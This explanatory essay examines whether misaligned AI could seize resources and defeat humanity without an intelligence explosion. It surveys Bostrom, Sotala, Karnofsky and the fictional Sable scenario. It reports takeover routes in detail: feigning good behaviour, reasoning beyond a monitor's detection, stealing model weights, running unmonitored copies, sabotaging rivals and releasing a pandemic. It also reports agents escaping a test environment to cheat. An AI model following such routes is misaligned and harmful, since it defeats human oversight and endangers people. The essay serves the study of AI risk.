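# Could a superintelligent AI seize resources and eliminate humanity without self-improvement?

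## The scenario and where it came from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control of the world against human wishes, in a way humans cannot reverse. In the best-known accounts the takeover follows a leap: an AI rewrites its own design, becomes better at rewriting it, and within days or months is so far ahead that nobody can oppose it. A less familiar version does without the leap. Human developers make AI systems highly capable through ordinary research and engineering, and those systems then gather enough money, computing power, industry and weapons to overpower humanity. In its barest form the scenario is a chain of six steps:

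1. Developers build highly capable AI systems.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers and users did not intend.
3. The misaligned systems acquire resources.
4. The resources and the ability together give them a decisive advantage over humanity.
5. They use it.
6. Humans die, or survive with no further influence over the future.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If each of the six steps had a 90 percent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole chain would have about a 53 percent chance, so moderate doubts about several steps add up to a large doubt about the outcome.

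The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the older story its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for a reading group on the book, divides that story into four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The seed AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities explode. Next, it prepares in secret, feigning good behaviour and escaping human control if necessary. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition. The scenario without self-improvement drops the second phase, because human developers improve the AI instead, but keeps the secret preparation and the open attack.

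### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. One example would be a system that did better science than the best scientists, and wrote better software and planned better military campaigns than professionals. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Much of the argument concerns weaker systems, either "human-level" or "modestly superhuman".

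Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. Suppose an AI finds a training method that makes its successor ten percent better at research, and the successor uses the extra ability to find the next method. The loop can run slowly, but in an intelligence explosion, or "foom", it runs so fast that ability leaps within days to months. For example, an AI that was an average programmer in March could surpass every human research team by May.

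*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) defines Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Joshua Fox, a reader of Grace's summary, gave the example of the short period when only the United States had atomic bombs and, had it been ruthless, could have attacked Soviet cities before the Soviet Union could retaliate. Another reader doubted that this would have been enough, since the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

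An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps with almost any aim. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, asked readers to imagine an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Though it bears people no ill will, it has reasons to acquire hardware, which would let it calculate more decimals, and to keep people from switching it off. The same reasoning holds for an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. Bostrom's list of instrumental goals also includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving technology and becoming more intelligent, and he credits the idea behind it to two papers that Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. His second thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together, the two theses support the second and third steps of the chain, that intelligence alone will not make an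 AI benevolent and that an indifferent AI may still want what humans have.

Bostrom argued that almost any goal gives a superintelligence with mature technology and no rivals a reason to take more resources, because it can acquire them with very little effort. But he wrote that agents that lack the technology or face rivals of similar power may often find that doing so isn't worth the effort. This qualification matters more without an intelligence explosion, because an AI that has not pulled far ahead of everyone else could be in either position.

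There is some evidence that present systems pursue goals of this kind. In August 2026, researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment when they faced problems they could not solve legitimately. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, noted that the agents had worked hard on better internet infrastructure for themselves, often reasoning that it might be generally useful, without a specific explanation of how it would help them cheat.

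### Four meanings of "without self-improvement"

The phrase covers several situations, and writers do not always say which one they have in mind.

The AI may be unable to improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good allowed in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, although he thought it "odds on" that it did not. The inability could also be narrower, since an AI might be a brilliant engineer and negotiator but a mediocre designer of AIs.

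Alternatively, AI might improve slowly and under human direction. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) calls something close to this a soft takeoff, in contrast to the hard takeoff of an intelligence explosion. Slow progress need not stop at a low level. In *Levels of AI Self-Improvement*, Alexey Turchin suggests that AI could reach the combined intelligence of all humanity, which he calls "mild superintelligence", without recursive self-improvement.

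An AI might also be able to build a better AI but choose not to. Good recognized that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, Alex Mennen (2017) argues more generally that an AI that cannot make sure its successor will share its preferences faces the same alignment problem as human developers, and may hold back for the same reason they should. Bostrom's list includes both greater intelligence and keeping one's goals intact, so it gives an AI reasons both for and against building a better one. He adds that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own.

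Finally, an AI that could enter the self-improvement loop, or has just entered it, may become able to seize power, and do so, before it has improved much. Mennen describes this possibility in the same essay.

All four count here as takeover without self-improvement, but they leave humans facing different opponents. If the AI cannot improve itself, its abilities will be roughly the same a year after it acts, apart from what it gains from extra resources. If it merely chose not to improve itself, or acted before doing so, an intelligence explosion could still follow the takeover.

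### From Good to Krakovna

The idea of an intelligence explosion came first, and for a long time the danger from superintelligent AI was tied to it. In his 1962 essay, Good imagined teaching a machine how it was built and asking it to design a larger and far more economical one, after which science would develop explosively. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument its famous form. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth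 century. He added that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote him often omit, though Gizmodo included it.

Good's argument suggests that each new machine may be better than the last, but it doesn't establish how quickly they would improve. If each improvement is also harder to find, progress could be slow for decades.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog, mainly about how fast AI would advance. Their posts were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky argued that all earlier progress had left the process or mind producing it almost unchanged. Natural selection produced cats, which did not redesign natural selection, and scientists invented new methods using the same brains as the first farmers.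 An AI that understood and rewrote its own design would have no such fixed part, so he saw no reason for it to keep to past growth rates. He answered the worry that each gain might require exponentially more effort than the last by arguing that evolution had exerted roughly constant pressure on the human line and had not needed exponentially more time for each step.

Hanson answered with the example of an imaginary firm, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make further improvements, and keep the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. An investor would want to know why this firm should succeed where others had not. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early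 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and he expected AI to need the same. Even twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply that power only about a millionfold (2^20), which he did not think would let a single AI take over the world.

Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed. Hanson summed up Yudkowsky's fear as a single AI that grows, within a few weeks and mostly on its own, from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over. This summary ties takeover to rapid growth, so a reader whom Hanson persuaded that AI would not grow that fast could easily conclude that there was nothing left to fear.

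Bostrom's book centres on the intelligence explosion, but most parts of the danger it describes don't depend on one. He listed six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control, each substantially exceeding the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Only one, amplifying its own intelligence, is self-improvement. The others are strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, derives the catastrophe from three premises: that a superintelligence would have the means to bring the Earth's resources under its control, that its final goals could be almost anything, and that it would want resources whatever its goals were. Self-improvement is on a separate branch, as a reason to expect that superintelligence will exist at all, so the three premises are unaffected if developers reach superintelligence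 another way.

In Bostrom's account, the explosion also puts one project far ahead of the others, which the map leaves out. According to Grace's summary, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its lead over its rivals is wide enough, and a faster takeoff widens the lead. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to that summary, thought this was the only part of the case that set AI apart from other technologies. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that small groups with a lead fall behind larger ones that keep doing research. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He called such a jump conceivable but unlikely, and without rapid change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. *Superintelligence 8* records a different objection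 from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who argued that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a comparable gain in power, and that a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

Viktoriya Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, stated the scenario without the explosion directly in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015). She thought an explosion fairly likely, but wrote that she would expect general AI to be an existential risk even if she knew that one was impossible. She gave six reasons. Researchers, companies and governments all gain by building the most powerful AI they can as fast as they can, and physical limits on intelligence probably lie well above the human level. Advanced systems would by default try to preserve themselves and gather resources. They would do what people asked for and not what people wanted,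 as when a genetic algorithm meant to design an oscillator built a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. Common sense and ethics are hard to write into code, and an optimiser tends to push whatever its designers left out to extreme values. Even an AI that understood human values perfectly might not adopt them, much as people understand what evolution selected them for and eat sugar anyway. An AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of machines, and many researchers would be tempted not to keep it offline because doing so is inconvenient.

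Krakovna questioned the view that slow progress would leave humans in control. She said that "slow" might still mean months or years, and that governments and academia respond slowly and coordinate badly.

Her reasons support some steps in the chain better than others. The incentives support the first step, and the next four reasons make a fair case that a powerful AI would have the wrong aims and would want resources. For the fourth step, where the AI becomes strong enough to win, she offers little beyond the difficulty of containment, and an AI that nobody can delete is still far from able to defeat every army. Her essay therefore leaves open Christiano's question about where the lead would come from. Later writers took it up, among them Kaj Sotala, who argued in 2016 that a decisive advantage does not require a hard takeoff.

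### Why the missing step matters

Krakovna complained that sceptics of AI risk often said an intelligence explosion sounds like science fiction and that there is therefore not much to worry about. That conclusion follows only if an intelligence explosion is the sole route to catastrophe. If the scenario without one is plausible, proving that AIs can never improve themselves quickly does not rule it out. The sceptic would have to show something else, such as that developers will not build misaligned systems or that such systems could not defeat humanity.

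Later statements of the danger focus on how capable AI agents are and what they want, not on how they became that way. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, bases a six-premise argument on the claim that agents much more intelligent than humans would plausibly have instrumental reasons to seek power over humans if their objectives were problematic. Even *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research institute Forethought, describes the risk of takeover simply as the risk that advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it.

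The difference also matters for preventing a catastrophe. Mennen expects an AI that skips the explosion to exceed humans by a smaller margin, so its takeover attempt would be more likely to fail and containment would be more worthwhile. He thinks containment is probably hopeless against an AI that has already been through an explosion.

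## The view that one decisive advantage would be enough

Krakovna's essay left open how an AI that had never become far more capable than everyone else could grow strong enough to defeat humanity. Kaj Sotala, who worked on the question with funding from the Foundational Research Institute, answered that the AI could be about as able as human experts at most things, as long as it was better at one kind of attack than humanity was at defending against it and could keep itself running afterwards.

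### Which abilities, and at what level

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala (2016) considered the usual debate over hard and soft takeoffs too narrow, because a hard takeoff would be sufficient but not necessary for a decisive strategic advantage. He asked instead which skills an AI needs to gain that advantage, and how good it must be at them relative to humans. Earlier writers could skip this question because they assumed a hard takeoff would make the AI vastly superior in every respect, so it would win whichever skill turned out to matter.

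In his example, an AI is better at biological warfare than humanity is at biological defence, and is moderately skilled at logistics and production. It attacks, society collapses, and the AI expands using factories it bought legally and abandoned buildings. The AI doesn't need to be great at physics or at designing AIs to do this.

Put schematically, the AI has a decisive advantage if there is at least one field of conflict *f* in which two things are true:

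1. O(*f*) > D(*f*), where O is the AI's ability to attack in that field and D is humanity's ability to defend.
2. R ≥ N(*f*), where R is what the AI can build, run and repair by itself, and N is what it would have to replace after such an attack.

After an intelligence explosion, the first condition would hold in every field and R would be enormous. Sotala's argument needs it to hold in only one. If there were five fields, each with an independent 10 percent chance that offence exceeds defence, the chance that it does so in at least one would be 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5). Real fields are not independent, since people who are careless about one danger are probably careless about others, so the figure only illustrates how quickly small chances add up. The second condition makes success less likely, because the more an attack destroys, the more the AI has to replace. Sotala points out that destroying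 civilisation would do an AI little good if it relied on human-run power plants. How far AIs could do without human workers is itself disputed.

Winning in field *f* must also be enough to settle the whole conflict. An AI that nobody could beat at bank fraud would be rich, but that would not put it in power. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay from the effective altruism movement's online forum, includes this requirement in its "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if offence beats defence in even one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is close to true by definition. The difficulty is working out which domains are sufficient, and the history of weapons gives reason for caution, since cannon made castles nearly useless but states went on defending themselves by other means.

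Sotala gives some reasons to think that a small advantage might be enough. He quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote that attackers usually benefit from new technology first, because they adapt faster than institutions and ignore laws, and because destroying things is easier than protecting or repairing them. Defenders have to stop every attack, and a new kind of attack is especially hard to stop, as the hijackings of September 11, 2001 were. But Schneier also wrote that society mostly wins anyway, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system. Sotala's argument therefore depends on AI making that much damage possible.

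If one decisive advantage is enough, the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky over the speed of improvement matters less. Christiano's 10,000-fold jump in productivity also matters less, because an AI that wins with one weapon doesn't have to outproduce anyone. Sotala notes that ordinary economic growth, without any "foom", has often given one side a temporary military advantage.

The level of ability an AI needs also depends on its goals. An AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi can use any method that removes the threat to its calculations. An AI built to maximise the happiness of the people now alive cannot risk killing many of them, so it would need a less destructive route to power, which may take more skill. But Sotala also mentions that an AI that values human happiness in general, without caring about any particular humans, might kill everyone and then create happy people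 in simulations. If he is right, the AIs with the least concern for living people would become dangerous first, because they would need less ability.

Sotala's last consideration is how precisely an AI can aim an attack. Countries generally avoid using engineered diseases because an epidemic could spread back to their own people, and an AI with no biological parts might not share that worry. But it would need electricity, which humans can survive without, and this could give people an advantage in some conflicts. An indiscriminate attack hurts both sides as long as they depend on the same economy, so an AI has less reason to hold back if it can cut off its opponents' supplies and spare its own. Sotala makes an exception for an AI that expects humans to destroy it soon, which may attack before it knows whether it could rebuild.

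Two years later, Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, called these skills "crucial capabilities". He argued that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have the abilities a takeover requires, so an AI with only those abilities should worry them just as much, even if it were "dumb" in other ways. The AI would only have to excel in the dimensions of intelligence that matter, which was his answer to critics who say that talk of superintelligence is confused because intelligence has many dimensions. He named social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and said that there were surely others. How capable an AI must be in any of these areas to be dangerous depends on how well the world defends itself.

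To show that enormous harm doesn't require superhuman intelligence, Sotala observed that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war. A person who did so would not rule the world afterwards. Sotala calls this lesser kind of power a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to cause a global catastrophe with at least ten million deaths. In the full chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019), he argued that it may be unwise to study only decisive advantages when an AI could do so much damage without one.

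In one of his examples, which involves no attack, a strategic AI is officially only an adviser to Google throughout. Google begins to follow its advice and becomes more powerful. The company's actions become more questionable, but by then it is too strong for society to stop. Meanwhile, code that the AI wrote, which people find hard to understand, sabotages other AI projects until Google dominates the world.

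### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tell a much longer story of this kind, about a fictional AI called Sable, in three chapters of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarises the story of Sable, an AI trained by a company called Galvanic. Sable has long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic tests it for sixteen hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that run most modern AI, using hard mathematical problems. These include the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved when the book came out. Sable spends part of that time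 acquiring knowledge and refining how it thinks. Its reasoning changes so much that Galvanic's monitoring no longer detects thoughts of escape, and Sable concludes that it could accomplish more without Galvanic's restrictions. It solves a few modest problems but leaves the Riemann hypothesis alone to avoid attention. It also thinks in a way that will lead Galvanic's next round of training to pass its plan on to later copies.

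Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies begin to coordinate. They steal the file that contains the model and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs. Over the next months Sable earns and steals money, befriends isolated people, promotes robotics and sabotages rival AI developers. Then it causes a pandemic. The treatments depend on computation that only AI can supply, so humanity turns over its hardware to Sable. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of the world's population is dead. Robots replace the missing workers, and more people die as the illness returns.

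Recursive self-improvement happens only in the last of the three chapters, three years after Sable left Galvanic. By then few people remain, and Sable finally understands its own workings well enough to write a better version of itself that keeps its memories and preferences. That version writes a still better one, and the process leads to a superintelligence that invents microscopic self-replicating factories and uses up the Earth.

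Sable does try to improve itself earlier, soon after its escape, but finds that further training would change its goals and that it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand. This is the obstacle that Mennen described. The early chapters still contain some weaker kinds of improvement. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a video version of the story, quotes passages in which Sable learns new ways to think on its first night and later builds an obedient version of itself that is smarter only in biomedicine. Sable has then built a better AI, at least in one field, but that AI doesn't go on to build another. The takeover therefore happens without an intelligence explosion, though not entirely without self-improvement.

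Sable also meets both of Sotala's conditions. The disease gets past humanity's defences, and the attack leaves power stations and data centres intact and enough people alive to run them until robots can.

Yudkowsky and Soares chose this order because they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario, as they explain in an online supplement, *Why did Sable's expansion phase go that way?* Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the first night to superintelligence, which they consider entirely plausible. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's statement of its position, similarly describes the self-improvement feedback loop as one of several reasons why AI is unlikely to stay at the human level for long. Other reasons are that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can sometimes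 give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

### Whether the story needs a sudden jump

The journalist Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), argued that the book depends on a fast takeoff even though it barely mentions one. If AI improves steadily, developers can study weaker systems and learn from their failures. She argued that the authors could be so sure present research will fail only if the dangerous AI is radically different from everything before it. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff. She printed his reply and disagreed.

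Max Harms, arguing MIRI's side in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), replied that the book's story deliberately leaves out anything like an intelligence explosion until Sable controls the planet, to show that the argument works without one. Collier conceded in the comments that her wording had been too extreme, but she still thought the story needed a radical discontinuity, because Sable gains a new ability and desire to escape overnight and can take over the world within months. Another commenter replied that earlier runs had probably had the same thoughts but had not been clever enough to act on them, so the change was only one of degree.

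*Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, a supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, explains why they think a difference of degree could be enough. In a nuclear chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces an average of 0.98 new ones, about 13 percent of the original number remains after a hundred generations. If it produces 1.02, there are more than seven times as many as at the start. This small difference determines whether a reactor fizzles out or explodes. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AI has a similar threshold, like the one between chimpanzees and humans, though they write that their argument does not require it. The analogy shows that such thresholds exist in nature, but it gives no reason to expect that an AI would cross one while it was still only modestly superhuman.

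Collier also wrote in the comments that no level of intelligence guarantees the ability to take over the world, since the result depends on how people and other AIs respond. Sotala would agree, as his condition compares offence with defence, but he uses the comparison to argue that a fairly weak AI might win, while her point is that a fairly strong one might lose. She was particularly doubtful about biology. The biologists she had spoken to were extremely sceptical that anyone could do what takeover stories describe without many rounds of slow, real-world experiments.

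*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports the book's answer to this, which is that a superintelligence would run better simulations, extract more from existing data, and design its technology with enough margin to work despite the remaining uncertainty. Kraus grants that this could speed up research a great deal, but he doubts that it would make the most ambitious inventions easy, especially for a moderately superhuman AI. Humanity would face that kind of AI if there were no intelligence explosion, so the book's answer is weakest in the case this report considers.

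Kraus also argues that people could make most of the obstacles Sable faces harder to overcome. Researchers could stop when an AI starts to think in a language they can't read. Companies could protect their models from theft, laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI models could check everything a powerful one writes. He finds it implausible that the world would do as little of this as it does in Sable's story. Sable is capable enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but hundreds of companies adopt it without any real testing, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the cyberattacks or the plague. By the time such a system existed, there might also be billions of other capable AI agents to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not know how to steer those agents either, and that the agents might cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

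The authors do not ultimately rely on the details of the Sable scenario. SuperSummary quotes their comparison with Stockfish, a chess program far better than any human. People can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is fair for a superintelligence that has its own resources. But Stockfish starts every game with as many pieces as its opponent, while Sable starts with no army or power stations and humanity has all of them. Chess players can beat a better opponent if they start with enough extra pieces, and an AI with a narrow edge would face a similar handicap.

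### Evidence from software

Software has the best figures on whether attackers or defenders are gaining from AI. The main measure is the count of entries in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVEs), which numbers each known security flaw. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported that the count was running more than 46 percent above the original forecast for the year, which pointed to about 66,000 flaws. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November.

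An increase in recorded flaws doesn't necessarily mean more danger, because a flaw enters the catalogue when somebody finds and reports it, and the software's makers can then fix it. The danger depends on whether attackers or defenders find a flaw first, and there is evidence for both.

Google's security researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers had exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). The monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Much of the increase came from faster use of flaws that vendors had already fixed, and the researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out the original weakness from the fix. This increases the risk for everyone who is slow to install updates, and organisations have been getting slower. *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (Tenable,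 2026) reports that the median time to fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, and that exploited flaws were the most common way into a system, at 31 percent of data breaches.

The security company VulnCheck, which counts exploited flaws differently, found less change. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. This was 1.4 for every hundred new flaws, down from 1.9 a year earlier. The falling share is weak evidence, because it would fall even if attackers exploited more flaws, as long as the number of new flaws grew faster. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication is better evidence, and it hardly changed. VulnCheck put it at about 200, compared with 194 in the same period of 2025 and 196 in 2024. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI tools discovered,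 a share no higher than for other flaws.

These figures count only the attacks that someone noticed, mostly by human criminals, so they are weak evidence of what a capable AI working in secret could do. The backlog may be more relevant to that question. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings through Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for security flaws, and only 126 of them had become published CVEs when VulnCheck wrote. Some of the rest may be duplicates or mistakes, and publication often waits for a fix. But if a large share is genuine, AI is finding weaknesses much faster than people can deal with them, and a hostile AI with similar skill could find the same ones.

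So far, AI has given attackers more opportunities but has not caused the collapse of defences that Sotala's first condition describes. An advantage in software alone also seems unlikely to be enough. Sable's intrusions get it money, machines and a copy of itself, but it still needs a disease to defeat humanity.

### Evidence from biology

The case for offence is thought to be strongest in biology, although the evidence there is also the thinnest. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* rates biology "strongly offense dominant" and cyberspace only moderately so, but describes these ratings as speculative. In a paper from the research organisation RAND, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) concluded that AI models released in 2024 could already help motivated people to develop biological weapons, and that flawed safety assessments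 might be creating a false sense of security.

That conclusion concerns only whether someone could make a weapon. Sotala's condition is much stronger, because the weapon must also defeat every defence the world can put up, on a scale that ends organised resistance. The historical record is somewhat reassuring, since biological attacks have not become noticeably more frequent or more damaging even though the cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold. But the people who might have carried out such attacks could have caught the disease themselves. If Sotala is right that this has restrained them, the record is a poor guide to an attacker that cannot fall ill.

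Defenders can also reduce an AI's advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suggest, in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, that governments could require every laboratory that makes DNA to check that it isn't producing anything known to be dangerous, and that a great effort could make the internet more secure. They add that extra time helps only if humanity uses it. Screening for known dangers would be less useful against an AI that could invent new ones, so other measures would be needed as well.

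Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks those other measures could be very strong. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AIs wipe out humanity with biological weapons by about 2030. In the same scenario, medicine can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin argues that defenders would have such technology too. If the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could put sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters in people's buildings. He considers a quick extermination far from certain, though he thinks a biological war with AIs would be extremely dangerous and does not expect a clean victory.

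In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, and that the real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he objected that the AIs doing the preparing couldn't be trusted. In his scenario, every leading AI is misaligned, and a misaligned AI would avoid building the one defence that would stop it. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, made the same point in the discussion. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress, was more hopeful. He thought an AI might give itself away if it kept failing to come up with defences that human experts could think of. He also thought a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one might still be in time, because sensors and filters would take years to install, and so would much of what a takeover requires.

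Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences early even if they could. He asked why nobody had already made an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. He also noted that Covid-19 had not led to a ban on the riskiest virus research or to massive investment in protection.

Much of this exchange assumes an intelligence explosion. Without one, several companies would probably have AIs of similar ability, and a hostile system would find it harder to control all the research on defence. It would also need a smaller lead if the defences were never built. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that a defensive AI has to obey the law, while a hostile one can steal money and break into computers, but the defender can work openly with governments and spend far more. The essay recommends many imperfect layers of protection, so that one layer stops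 the attacks another misses. Three independent layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks would let through only one in a thousand. However, an intelligent attacker would look for attacks that every layer misses, and the layers would have to be in place before it started looking.

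## The view that sheer numbers would be enough

Sotala's AI has to be better than humanity at one kind of attack. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dropped that requirement in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity because they could come to match it in population and resources. He used "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, even if the whole world combined its forces against the AIs.

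Karnofsky put off the question of why AIs would want to overthrow humanity. He asked readers to suppose that humans, "for some weird reason", keep building AIs that work together to do so, and to consider who would win. He compared the AIs to a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that frightening. Unlike the people on that planet, however, the AIs would start out on computers that humans own and could switch off, and much of his argument is about how they might overcome this.

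### From copies to a base

The AI he imagines appears around 2036 and can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it would have enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

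The copies could then make money. Each might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, and their earnings would pay for more hardware, which would run more copies. Some could also look for ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thought the population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one. This process adds more AIs without making any of them cleverer, so it isn't recursive self-improvement, although research into efficiency comes close to it.

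It is easy to believe that AIs could earn a lot of money. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the yearly revenue of the leading AI developers will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year. But that money belongs to the companies, so the AIs would have to divert some of it or rely on their owners to spend it on more AIs, which the owners already want to do. Karnofsky expects humans to do most of the work of making AIs numerous and powerful because it is profitable.

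Next, the AIs would need a safe base, because humans could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are if it became obvious that the AIs meant to take over. In Karnofsky's scenario, they seek an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and factories. Human allies, won over by promises or threats, might buy the land and rent the machines in their own names. The AIs might also turn a company's data centre into their base while it appears to operate normally, or strike a deal with a government for protection. Once the base had enough weapons and allies, other countries would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today. They might see that the AIs were gathering resources and behaving badly without knowing how large the threat was.

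In the last step, AIs elsewhere join in. Humans could shut down the ones they caught, but would then lose the use of their own servers and robots, while the headquarters kept its own.

Restricting AI to a few machines would not necessarily prevent this. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who described such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If most of the world's computing power were not running AIs, a single escaped AI could rent or break into some of it, copy itself, earn money and expand with little competition.

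The first two steps are better supported than the third. Larger populations have often been ruled by smaller ones. In 1900, Britain governed India, which had several times as many people, with the help of better weapons, better organisation and many Indian soldiers and officials. A hundred million AIs with no territory or army could be governed too. Karnofsky seems to have seen this, since he emphasises allies and a base, but he doesn't estimate how likely the AIs would be to get them.

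### Counting the copies

Karnofsky's several hundred million copies come from a single division. A copy-year is one copy of an AI model running for one year, and

copy-years = operations used to train the model ÷ operations one copy uses in a year.

In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations (elementary calculations, such as multiplications) and that a copy uses 10^14 per second. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy uses about 3.16 × 10^21 operations a year. The operations used for training could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million.

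Karnofsky took his inputs from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated what advanced AI would need using comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. Neither input is her central estimate. His figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is about a tenth of hers, and with her figure the number of copies falls to 32 million. His figure for training is about ten times the computation she expected to be available in 2036, and by one of her methods there was only about a 30 percent chance that it would be enough. He chose these numbers to describe a world in which the AI arrives fairly early. He points out that her central assumptions together would give even more copies, because the more computation an AI takes to train, the more copies its developer can then run on the same machines.

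Conversely, if human-level AI takes little compute to train, the machines that trained it can run fewer copies. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most of the Claude models that his company, Anthropic, released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train. By Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a copy, 10^26 operations would be enough for about 32,000 copy-years, ten thousand times fewer than 10^30 would allow.

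| Assumptions | Operations for training | Operations per second per copy | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
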